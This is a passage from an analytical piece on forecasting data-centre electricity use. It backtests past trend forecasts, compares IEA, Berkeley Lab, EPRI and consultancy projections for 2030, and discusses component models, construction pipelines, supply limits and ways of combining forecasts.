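For a forecast made in 2006, the average growth comes from the doubling between 2000 and 2005. With five yearly changes and a five-year horizon, the calculation is the same as the one for worldwide electricity use in 2030. The typical yearly shock, K, is harder to estimate because the growth figures cover five years at a time, which hides the variation from year to year. One option is to use the 0.04 calculated from the Energy Institute's figures for 2020 to 2025, although those figures didn't exist in 2006.

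The central forecast is then another doubling by 2010. The formula's 95% range is 41% to 183% growth, or 22% to 227% after widening it by √2 for autocorrelation. Koomey's estimate of 36% growth is just outside the formula's range but inside the widened one. Using Berkeley Lab's later figures for both periods (90% growth, then 24%) gives the same result.

The result depends on the borrowed K. With K above 0.044, the formula's range would have included the 36%, and with K below 0.031, even the widened range would have excluded it.

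For a forecast made in 2016, Berkeley Lab's figures give growth for 2000 to 2005, 2005 to 2010 and 2010 to 2014. Assigning each year the average growth of its period gives 14 yearly changes with a K of 0.052. The true K must have been higher, since growth also varied within each period. The table compares the forecasts with later estimates by Shehabi and colleagues. It uses growth from 2014 instead of TWh because the 2014 baseline changed.

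| Data used | Period forecast | Central forecast of growth | 95% range | Range widened by √2 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | 2005 to 2010 | 100% | 41% to 183% | 22% to 227% | 36% |
| 2000 to 2014 | 2014 to 2020 | 47% | 6% to 104% | −8% to 133% | 27% to 77% |
| 2000 to 2014 | 2014 to 2023 | 78% | 16% to 173% | −3% to 226% | 193% |

The formula's range contained one of the three outcomes, while the widened range contained all three. This supports the correction for autocorrelation, since growth in this record came in long runs of fast and slow years. The support is weak, though, because the forecasts for 2020 and 2023 use the same data. A widened range from a slight fall to more than a tripling would also have been of little use to power grid planners.

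Using only recent years would have given a much worse result. A forecaster in 2016 might naturally have dropped the boom before 2005 as no longer relevant and used only 2010 to 2014, when growth averaged 1% a year. If growth had varied by one percentage point from year to year, even the widened range for 2020 would have been −11% to 26%, and use had already risen 27% by 2018. The range would have been too narrow because a short period of steady growth doesn't show how much growth can change.

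### Current forecasts for 2030

The IEA's forecasts changed quickly. Its *World Energy Outlook 2024* projected that data centres worldwide would use 515 TWh in 2030, with a range of 405 to 685 TWh, according to *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review for an international research programme on efficient equipment. In 2025 the IEA raised its projection for 2030 to 945 TWh, and in 2026 it put the figure at 950 TWh.

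The IEA estimates that worldwide use had reached 485 TWh by 2025. That was nearly as much as its 2024 projection for 2030, and already above the bottom of the projected range. The small change from 945 to 950 TWh is weak evidence that either figure is accurate, because the previous revision was more than 80%.

For the United States, Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab project 649 TWh in 2030. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the US electricity industry, projects 380 to 790 TWh.

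| Forecast | Region | Starting estimate (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | World | about 415 (2024) | 945 | 15% |
| IEA, 2026 | World | 485 (2025) | 950 | 14% |
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 192 (2024) | 649 (521 to 843) | 23% (18% to 28%) |
| EPRI, 2026 | United States | 177 to 192 (2024) | 380 to 790 | 12% to 28% |
| IEA, 2025 | United States | not given | about 430 | not given |

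Smith and colleagues' Berkeley Lab figure of 649 TWh is 51% higher than the IEA's 430 TWh. This is the most informative comparison because Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent. They attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. The IEA published its figure in early 2025, while Berkeley Lab used shipment data up to November 2025.

The IEA figure is also below the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range. Smith and colleagues produced that range by setting every uncertain parameter to its lowest or highest value at once, including chip shipments, the lifetime of AI servers and how hard they run. However, the scenarios vary chip shipments by only 15%. Between two releases of the data Smith and colleagues bought, the supplier cut its forecast of unit shipments in 2030 by as much as half. The effect on electricity was smaller, because part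 of that cut came from a change in how the supplier counted chips and its revenue forecasts rose, but 15% still looks narrow.

Smith and colleagues also state that they don't model technological breakthroughs, market shifts, or changes in supply chains, regulation or the availability of power. These exclusions would have covered virtualisation, the recession and the AI boom. The range of 521 to 843 TWh therefore shows how the result depends on the model's parameters and is not a 95% prediction interval.

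EPRI instead uses a list of data-centre projects in each state. Its low scenario assumes that developers finish most of the projects now under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning by 2030. The medium scenario includes all projects under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. The high scenario includes all projects under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning. In these scenarios, data centres use 9%, 13% and 17% of US electricity, compared with 4% to 5% today.

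EPRI's earlier scenarios assumed growth of 3.7% to 15% a year. The projected data centre share of US electricity in 2030 was 4.6% to 9.1%, according to The Well News' *Study Finds Data Center Electricity Use Could Double by 2030*. The top of that range is about the bottom of EPRI's new one. Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in the full EPRI report, *Powering Intelligence 2026*, put the increase at 60% and attribute it to the faster pace of development.

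A list of projects can show a boom before the electricity figures do, but developers announce more than they build. Shehabi and colleagues note that US utilities have consistently overestimated demand, and that counting projects that have not yet chosen a power supplier can inflate a forecast. EPRI allows for this by counting only a share of planned projects, but the shares it uses are judgements.

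Consultancies have revised their forecasts even more. Kamiya and Coroamă report that McKinsey's projection of US data-centre capacity in 2030 rose from 35 GW in January 2023 to more than 80 GW in September 2024. Boston Consulting Group raised its 2030 projection from 335–390 TWh to 800–1,050 TWh in nine months. Its newer forecast started from 325 TWh in 2024, which is 69% above Berkeley Lab's current estimate for that year. Applying the same growth rates to Berkeley Lab's figure would give about 470–620 TWh in 2030.

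Projections from different organisations span a wider range than any one organisation reports. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) cites EPRI's summary of nine recent projections for the United States in 2030, which run from 235 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh. The lowest is already below the 2025 estimates from the International Data Center Authority (256 TWh) and the Energy Institute (313 TWh). Either that projection was too low or those organisations define data centres more broadly, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

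### What one year of agreement is worth

The IEA reports that worldwide use grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projections. This is some evidence for those projections and against forecasts that growth would slow sharply straight away, including the IEA's own 2024 projection, which implied growth of roughly 7% a year from 2022.

Comparing forecasts with 2025 electricity use is a much weaker test of their accuracy for 2030, because forecasts that differ widely for 2030 can be close together for 2025. Starting from 415 TWh in 2024, growth of 10%, 15% and 20% a year would give 457, 477 and 498 TWh in 2025, and 735, 960 and 1,239 TWh in 2030. The 9% difference between the highest and lowest figures for 2025 is far smaller than the 62% gap between the Energy Institute's and the IEA's estimates for that year.

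One year's growth is also a poor estimate of the average growth rate. If growth varies by about 4 percentage points from year to year, as in the Energy Institute's series, an observed 17% is consistent with an average rate anywhere from 8% to 27%. At those rates, electricity use would grow from 485 TWh to between 720 and 1,570 TWh in 2030, before allowing for future shocks.

The IEA produced both the forecast and the estimate that appears to confirm it, so an error in its assumption about how hard servers run could affect both.

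A one-year forecast is also easier because most of the equipment that will determine electricity use has already been ordered or installed. Smith and colleagues note that chip orders extend six months to two years ahead, and forecasts beyond that are much less certain. When the IEA published its projection in April 2025, most of the equipment for that year was already ordered or in place, but its forecast for 2030 depends on chips that nobody has ordered yet.

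The 950 TWh projection also depends on growth slowing. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. The IEA gives reasons for a slowdown, such as bottlenecks in the supply of chips and energy equipment. But the agreement in 2025 came in a year of 50% growth at those sites, so it doesn't test whether growth will fall to half that rate.

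Berkeley Lab's projections show how the first year's result can mislead. The 192 TWh for 2024 was at the low end of the range that Shehabi and colleagues had projected. A forecaster judging by that year alone would have expected 2028 to be near the low end too, at about 325 TWh. Smith and colleagues now project 464 TWh for 2028, near the middle of the original range of 325 to 580 TWh.

Agreement between forecasts is even weaker evidence. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that six large operators will use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030. To check this, it multiplies the IEA's forecast of 945 TWh by 70%, the assumed share of very large data centres, and by 40%, the six firms' assumed share of those. The result, 265 TWh, is within the projected range, and the paper treats this as support from independent forecasts. Shares of 60% and 30%, also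 round guesses, would give 170 TWh, which is below the range. The check depends on the two assumed shares and can't show whether 945 TWh is right.

### Why published projections differ by a factor of nearly 40

Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed more than 100 publications on data-centre electricity use since 2014, about half of which covered the whole world. The worldwide projections for 2030 ranged from 210 to 7,900 TWh.

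Kamiya and Coroamă rated each study's quality on a six-point scale. All the lowest-rated studies used what they call temporal proxy extrapolation, which projects a starting estimate forward using an indicator such as internet traffic. The estimates and projections for 2023 in these studies ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh, compared with 190 to 560 TWh in the higher-rated studies. The average across all the extrapolation studies was 790 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă's own estimate, based partly on figures from 60 large operators, is 300 to 380 TWh.

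Extrapolations score badly partly by definition, because a study's method was one of the rating criteria. The two reviewers graded each study separately and then agreed on a score, after finding that they couldn't devise a fixed marking scheme. The comparison with company data is better evidence that the extrapolations were too high.

The highest projection comes from a 2015 paper by Andrae and Edler. They multiplied expected data-centre traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic, under three assumptions about how fast efficiency would improve. In their worst case, data centres would use nearly 8,000 TWh in 2030, and in their best case about 1,140 TWh. A difference of 14% a year in net growth produces that sevenfold gap over 15 years.

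Traffic was also a poor proxy for electricity. Servers use electricity mainly for computing, which doesn't necessarily grow as fast as the data they send. In *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton notes that internet traffic grew almost 20-fold over a decade while electricity use barely rose. Data centres' worldwide electricity use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, according to estimates that Kamiya and Coroamă rate as high quality.

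Another widely cited study, by Belkhir and Elmeligi in 2018, extended an estimate for 2008 at 12% a year and reached about 3,070 TWh in 2030. The IEA now expects a similar growth rate, 14% a year until 2030, but the study's error was to apply 12% to years that had already passed. It gave 704 TWh for 2017, more than three times the 205 TWh that a detailed component model later gave for 2018. Checking against estimates for the years since 2008 would have exposed the error before the forecast began.

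Simple extrapolation explains only part of the spread. Without the studies rated below medium and those with too little detail to rate, projections for 2030 still run from 320 to 2,100 TWh. The highest is 6.6 times the lowest, down from 38 times, which removes about half of the spread on a log scale. The 2,100 TWh figure is the top scenario from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Kamiya and Coroamă rate its study as high quality but think it may overstate how hard the equipment runs. Projections from detailed methods can therefore also differ by a large factor when they depend on assumptions about how many AI chips companies will buy.

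Low forecasts are not always more accurate either. Kamiya and Coroamă observe that cautious estimates were closer to the truth in earlier debates. In 1999, for example, a *Forbes* article suggested that the digital economy could take half of the US electric grid within a decade, but data centres' share was still under 2% in 2008. However, Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast and the IEA's 2024 forecast were both too low, although careful teams made them. Andrae's updated projection from 2020, still based on traffic, was 974 TWh for 2030, almost the same as the IEA's current figure. He made it before the AI boom, so the match is probably a coincidence.

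Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projections more than five years ahead. The US record suggests that even five years can be too long, since EPA's forecast went wrong within that time. Kamiya and Coroamă also calculated that worldwide use would reach 600 to 800 TWh in 2030 if growth of 8% to 13% a year continued, and 1,100 to 1,400 TWh at 20% a year. Starting from their 300 to 380 TWh in 2023, the slower rates give 350 to 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is 485 TWh, the top of that range, which suggests that their slower-growth extrapolation may be too low.

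## Adding information that the annual series lacks

Past electricity forecasts went wrong because of changes, such as virtualisation and GPU servers, that could not be seen in advance in the annual totals. Other evidence can sometimes supply the missing information. A forecaster can count the equipment that uses the electricity, check what developers are already building, or look at how similar quantities have behaved over longer periods.

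### Counting the equipment

The component model that Smith and colleagues built for Berkeley Lab calculates US data-centre electricity in four steps:

1. Find the number of servers in use: stock(t) = stock(t−1) + shipments(t) − shipments(t−L). L is the service life, which is 5 years for servers with AI chips.
2. Estimate the average power of one server: U × operating power + (1 − U) × idle power. U is utilisation, the share of its maximum work that a server does on average.
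3. Multiply the stock by the average power and the 8,760 hours in a year, then add up servers, storage and networking equipment.
4. Multiply by the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, to allow for cooling and electrical losses.

Suppose an AI server has a rated maximum of 10 kW but draws 7 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. If it answers users' requests (inference) at 20% utilisation, it averages 3.0 kW. If it trains models at 80% utilisation, it averages 6.0 kW. Smith and colleagues assume that training will take about 20% of AI servers' power in 2030, which makes average utilisation 32% and average power 3.6 kW. A million such servers would use 31.5 TWh a year, or about 36 TWh with the overhead factor of 1.14 that they estimate for AI sites.

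The model shows which inputs matter most. Smith and colleagues changed a few at a time and recalculated US electricity use in 2030.

| Change to the central case | 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | |
| 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs | 664 | +2.4% |
| AI chips last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% |
| Higher idle power and utilisation for inference | 782 | +20.6% |
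| Every input at its lowest value | 521 | −19.6% |
| Every input at its highest value | 843 | +29.9% |

Inference has the largest effect, and its inputs are among the least well measured. The +20.6% case raises idle power from 20% to 30% of the rated maximum and inference utilisation from 20% to 30%. In the example, average power rises by 28%, from 3.6 to 4.6 kW, which matches the increase that Smith and colleagues report for AI servers. Laboratory measurements support the 20% idle figure, but some industry experts told Smith and colleagues it could reach 50% in commercial use. Their previous report assumed 40% utilisation for inference, and they halved it on the advice of other experts, without measurements to confirm the change.

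A component model replaces one short series with several uncertain inputs. IDC provides the data and forecasts for both server and AI chip shipments. Its server forecast ends in 2029, so Smith and colleagues extended its growth rates to 2030. IDC also counts every custom AI chip in the world as a US shipment, although Google runs some of its TPUs abroad.

The model relies more on forecast shipments the further ahead it goes. The shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025. If AI servers last five years, those running in 2026 shipped between 2022 and 2026, so the data already cover most of those years. Those running in 2030 will ship between 2026 and 2030, so the entire 2030 stock is a forecast.

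Smith and colleagues call the combined range of 521 to 843 TWh a "stress test" and think it unlikely that every input will reach its extreme at once, but they give no probability. The range is also lopsided, which is not apparent from the totals. Its highest case keeps GPU shipments at IDC's forecast, so it doesn't allow for higher sales. The model is linear in shipments, so if 15% fewer chips remove 71 TWh, 50% fewer would remove about 237 TWh and leave 412 TWh, far below the bottom of the range.

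To attach a probability to a range, a forecaster has to give each input its own distribution, draw thousands of combinations and take the middle 95% of the results. If the changes in the table were 95% limits and their errors were independent, the combined effect would be the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives −14% to +21%, or about 557 to 784 TWh. But the changes in the table are judgements, and the inputs may not be independent. If chips become scarce, for example, operators may well keep them longer and run them harder.

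### Projects already under construction

Large data centres take so long to build that many of the sites due to open in the next two years are already visible. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how researchers find sites through news, permits and satellite images, then estimate their power from the cooling equipment outside. The estimates of the computing equipment's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely, so most of the database extends no more than two or three years ahead.

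A list of known sites can give a very different forecast from a trend line. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, based on ten observations of the record. Continuing that trend gives about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in July 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.0 million. But Epoch AI used its list of known sites to forecast nothing much larger than the 1.1 million of xAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, followed by a jump to more than 3 million by the end of that year.

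An earlier forecast from the same database shows how reliable the dates are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would reach 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the power of the computing equipment in November 2026 as 1,037 MW at Amazon's New Carlisle site, 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's Abilene site. Multiplying these figures by 1.2 or 1.4, Epoch AI's usual allowance for overheads, puts total power above 1 GW at the first two sites and at 1.0 to 1.2 GW at Abilene.

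The other two, Microsoft's Fayetteville site and Meta's Prometheus, had less equipment power than Abilene. With an overhead factor of 1.2, they were still just short of 1 GW eight and six months after their forecast dates, respectively. Colossus 2 was probably late too, since Epoch AI's estimate for April was half the computing power it expected in July. The forecast was about right on scale but too early, although the shortfalls at Fayetteville and Prometheus are within the error of the power estimates.

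Known data centre sites provide little information about 2030. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article, sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW, so construction has not yet begun on many of the data centres that will open in 2030. A lack of known sites for a later year is therefore not evidence of a slowdown.

### Supply limits and spending plans

A shortage limits growth while it lasts. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to continue until at least the end of 2027. Packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, can also limit output.

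Suppose the trend gives a range of 1.5x to 4x for next year's growth in chip sales, but memory makers can supply enough for only 2.2x. The forecaster should cut the range off at about 2.2x and lower the central figure, but the shortage does not justify raising the bottom. This limit matters less after a few years, because high prices encourage suppliers to build factories. The IEA sees near-term bottlenecks and possibly faster growth later.

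In a 2025 analysis, the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. Most such delays would postpone electricity demand rather than remove it.

Company budgets give information about roughly the next year. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. If a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year, the 2026 spending would buy 2.3 to 2.6 times as much as the 2025 spending did. This supports the 2.5x trend in chip sales for 2026, though not all of the money goes on chips.

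The same arithmetic makes the trend doubtful for later years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would make that spending about eight times as large.

The article also shows how the growth of chip production limits training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow 4x a year while the total grows 2.6x, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they will have all of it in under four years and can then grow no faster than the total. Other companies also need chips, so the real limit would come sooner. Developers could still put a larger share of their chips into one training run, but that share is limited too.

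### Why announced projects overstate what gets built

Companies announce far more data centres than they build, and many of the dates are unrealistic. SynMax, which monitors sites by satellite, reports in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that developers once claimed nearly 600 US projects with more than 30 GW would open in 2026. By April, SynMax thought about 200 projects and 10 GW were likely. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026) that the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. They consider 311 GW of this "phantom" demand.

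Announcing a site costs little, and some developers do it before they have a customer, finance or a grid connection. They may also ask several utilities to power the same project, so the utilities' queues contain more projects than developers intend to build. A forecaster who adds up the announcements will count projects that had no realistic chance of being built.

How much to discount announced projects depends on which ones are counted. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the data company Sightline Climate found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW due in 2026, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that such projects never belonged in a 2026 forecast. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, checks permits, equipment and satellite images, and its forecast for the large cloud companies' own US and Canadian sites changed by only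 about 1% in six months. That is a good reason not to treat every missed announcement as a cancelled data centre. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it is defending.

Specialists disagree about how much US data center capacity will open in 2026, even though the year has already begun. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* disputes SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW. SynMax says it has held its view since January, but its April article gave about 10 GW. Developers had claimed 30 GW, so these forecasts imply that about a third, a half or 70% of that capacity will open on time. Discounting developers' claims by a rate taken from only one of these forecasts could therefore cause a large error.

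Past delays help check the discount. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% ran late and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). It is better to apply separate discounts to announced sites, cleared land and finished buildings, and to adjust them each year as results come in.

### Borrowing from similar series

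Partial pooling draws an uncertain estimate towards the average of similar cases. The weight depends on how precise the estimate is and how much the cases differ:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² / (τ² + se²)

Here se is the standard error of the series' own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across the group. A short, noisy record has a large se, so it gets little weight.

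Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, a log growth rate of 0.40. Suppose this estimate comes from three yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a standard error of 0.17. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* includes cost data for four kinds of computer hardware: transistors, hard disks, DRAM memory and laser diodes. Their costs fell at log rates of 0.50, 0.58, 0.45 and 0.36 a year, which average 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.09.

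The weight on the AI estimate is then 0.22, and the pooled rate is 0.46, or 1.58x a year. The 95% range narrows from 1.06x–2.1x to 1.35x–1.85x, but this narrowing is justified only if the comparison technologies are suitable. If the forecaster had chosen technologies averaging 0.10 a year, about the rate for solar panels, with a spread of 0.10, the pooled estimate would be 1.19x. The spread of 0.09 could also easily be too small, because four technologies are too few to estimate it well.

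A Bayesian prior serves the same purpose, but it can come from any earlier evidence or judgement instead of a group of series. The prior is a range that the forecaster writes down before using the record, and the same formula combines it with the record. AI spending, for example, has grown about 1.7x a year. A forecaster who thinks that budgets will limit growth to 2030 might choose a prior centred on 1.25x a year. If the prior and the recent trend are equally uncertain, the result is their average on the log scale, 1.46x. Multiplying by 1.58x for cheaper computing power gives chip-sales growth of 2.3x a year instead of 2.7x. After four years, sales would be nearly twice as high at the faster rate.

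Falling hardware costs have many precedents, and AI chips share much of their manufacturing with the transistors and memory in Farmer and Lafond's data. Those series record unit costs, so they contain no precedent for AI spending. It is therefore better to split the total into hardware costs and spending, and to use past technologies to forecast only the costs.

### Borrowing the noise

Past technologies may be more useful for estimating how erratic growth is. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of the shocks was roughly:

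K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly log rate of improvement

The line has an R² of 0.87. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that risky investments may bring faster progress, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. They also fitted a curve, K = 0.51 × rate^0.72, which has an R² of 0.73 and gives much lower noise at high rates than the line does. The table compares both fits with the data used earlier.

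| Series | Log growth per year | K in its own record | K from the line | K from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity, world | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nvidia's revenue | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| AI chip sales | 0.92 | too few yearly values | 0.72 | 0.48 |

For chip sales, the borrowed figure is the only one available, and it is weakly supported. DNA sequencing is the only technology in the set that improved nearly as fast, and its noise of 0.83 raises the line. Transistors had a K of 0.24, well below the 0.40 on the line.

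Still, the lower figure of about 0.5 is a sensible reason for caution. If average growth is 2.5x, next year's 95% range runs from about 0.9x to 6.7x, before allowing for error in the average. That range includes the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, which a forecaster using only the steady quarters since 2024 would consider almost impossible.

For electricity, the six smooth values could understate the noise. If the borrowed K of 0.12 gets the same weight as the series' own four degrees of freedom, the pooled K is the square root of the average of the two variances, or 0.089. The Energy Institute's series, which puts world use at 788 TWh in 2025, then gives a 95% range for 2030 of about 790 to 2,890 TWh, compared with 900 to 2,500 TWh after the correction for autocorrelation. Starting from the IEA's 485 TWh, with the same growth rate, would lower both ranges in the same proportion. The narrower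 range still seems reasonable as the main one, because electricity use depends on a large stock of machines that changes more smoothly than a price. The wider range allows for the possibility that the five similar growth rates may come from an unusually calm period.

A forecaster can also use data on something that drives the series being forecast. Lafond and colleagues forecast the costs of 51 products and technologies from cumulative production, and their forecasts were about as accurate as those based on time alone, because production usually grew so smoothly. The production data were still useful for estimating how costs would change if production changed. Chip data can be used in the same way to estimate how electricity use would change if the number of chips changed.

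### Combining a trend with a component forecast

Averaging a trend forecast with a component forecast can reduce error because the two are often wrong for different reasons. Berkeley Lab estimates that the United States used 76 TWh in 2018 and 192 TWh in 2024, and continuing that average growth rate gives about 485 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues' component forecast is 649 TWh. The geometric mean of the two forecasts is 561 TWh.

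Before averaging the two forecasts, the forecaster should find out why they differ. Here growth in the component model rises from 14% in 2024 to 29% in 2026, because IDC expects shipments of AI servers to increase. If there is good evidence for that increase, the component forecast deserves more weight. If the forecaster can't decide, equal weights are a reasonable default, since six years of data aren't enough to estimate better weights.

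The range around the average depends on whether the two forecasts make the same mistakes. If each has a standard error of s on the log scale and the errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of their average is:

s × √((1 + r)/2)

The table uses an assumed s of 0.25 for both forecasts. The middle column applies the earlier formula for the effective number of models.

| Correlation between the errors | Equivalent number of independent forecasts | 95% range for 2030 (TWh) |
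|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 397 to 793 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 367 to 858 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 352 to 893 |

A high correlation seems likely here, because Berkeley Lab's past estimates and the forecast use the same component model and shipment data from the same supplier. If AI servers idle at 30% of their rated power instead of 20%, both the 2024 starting point and the 2030 forecast are too low, so two forecasts can agree closely even when both are wrong.

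Shared inputs can also weaken outside checks. Smith and colleagues kept their old assumptions about storage and networking partly because the resulting shares of energy use were close to estimates from the research firm Omdia. But Omdia also supplied their figures for the mix of AI servers and the split between training and inference. Similarly, Epoch AI usually infers the chips at a site from its own database of who owns which chips, so its count of computing power by site isn't a fully independent check on its estimates of chip sales.

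Satellite evidence of new buildings is a better check on a model built from chip shipments. Smith and colleagues' central case implies that electricity use grows from 192 TWh in 2024 to about 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026. If data centres use half the capacity of their grid connections, as they assume, this growth requires about 10 GW of new connections in 2025 and 15 or 16 GW in 2026. SynMax estimates that about 11 GW opened in 2025, and its later forecast for 2026 is 14 to 16 GW.

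The match is encouraging because the two methods rely on mostly different data, but it depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 40% instead of 50%, the model would imply about 19 GW of capacity in 2026, closer to SemiAnalysis's 21 GW. Definitions of capacity may also differ. A match in 2026 would support the component model's starting point but would not test the chip shipments that its 2030 figure depends on.
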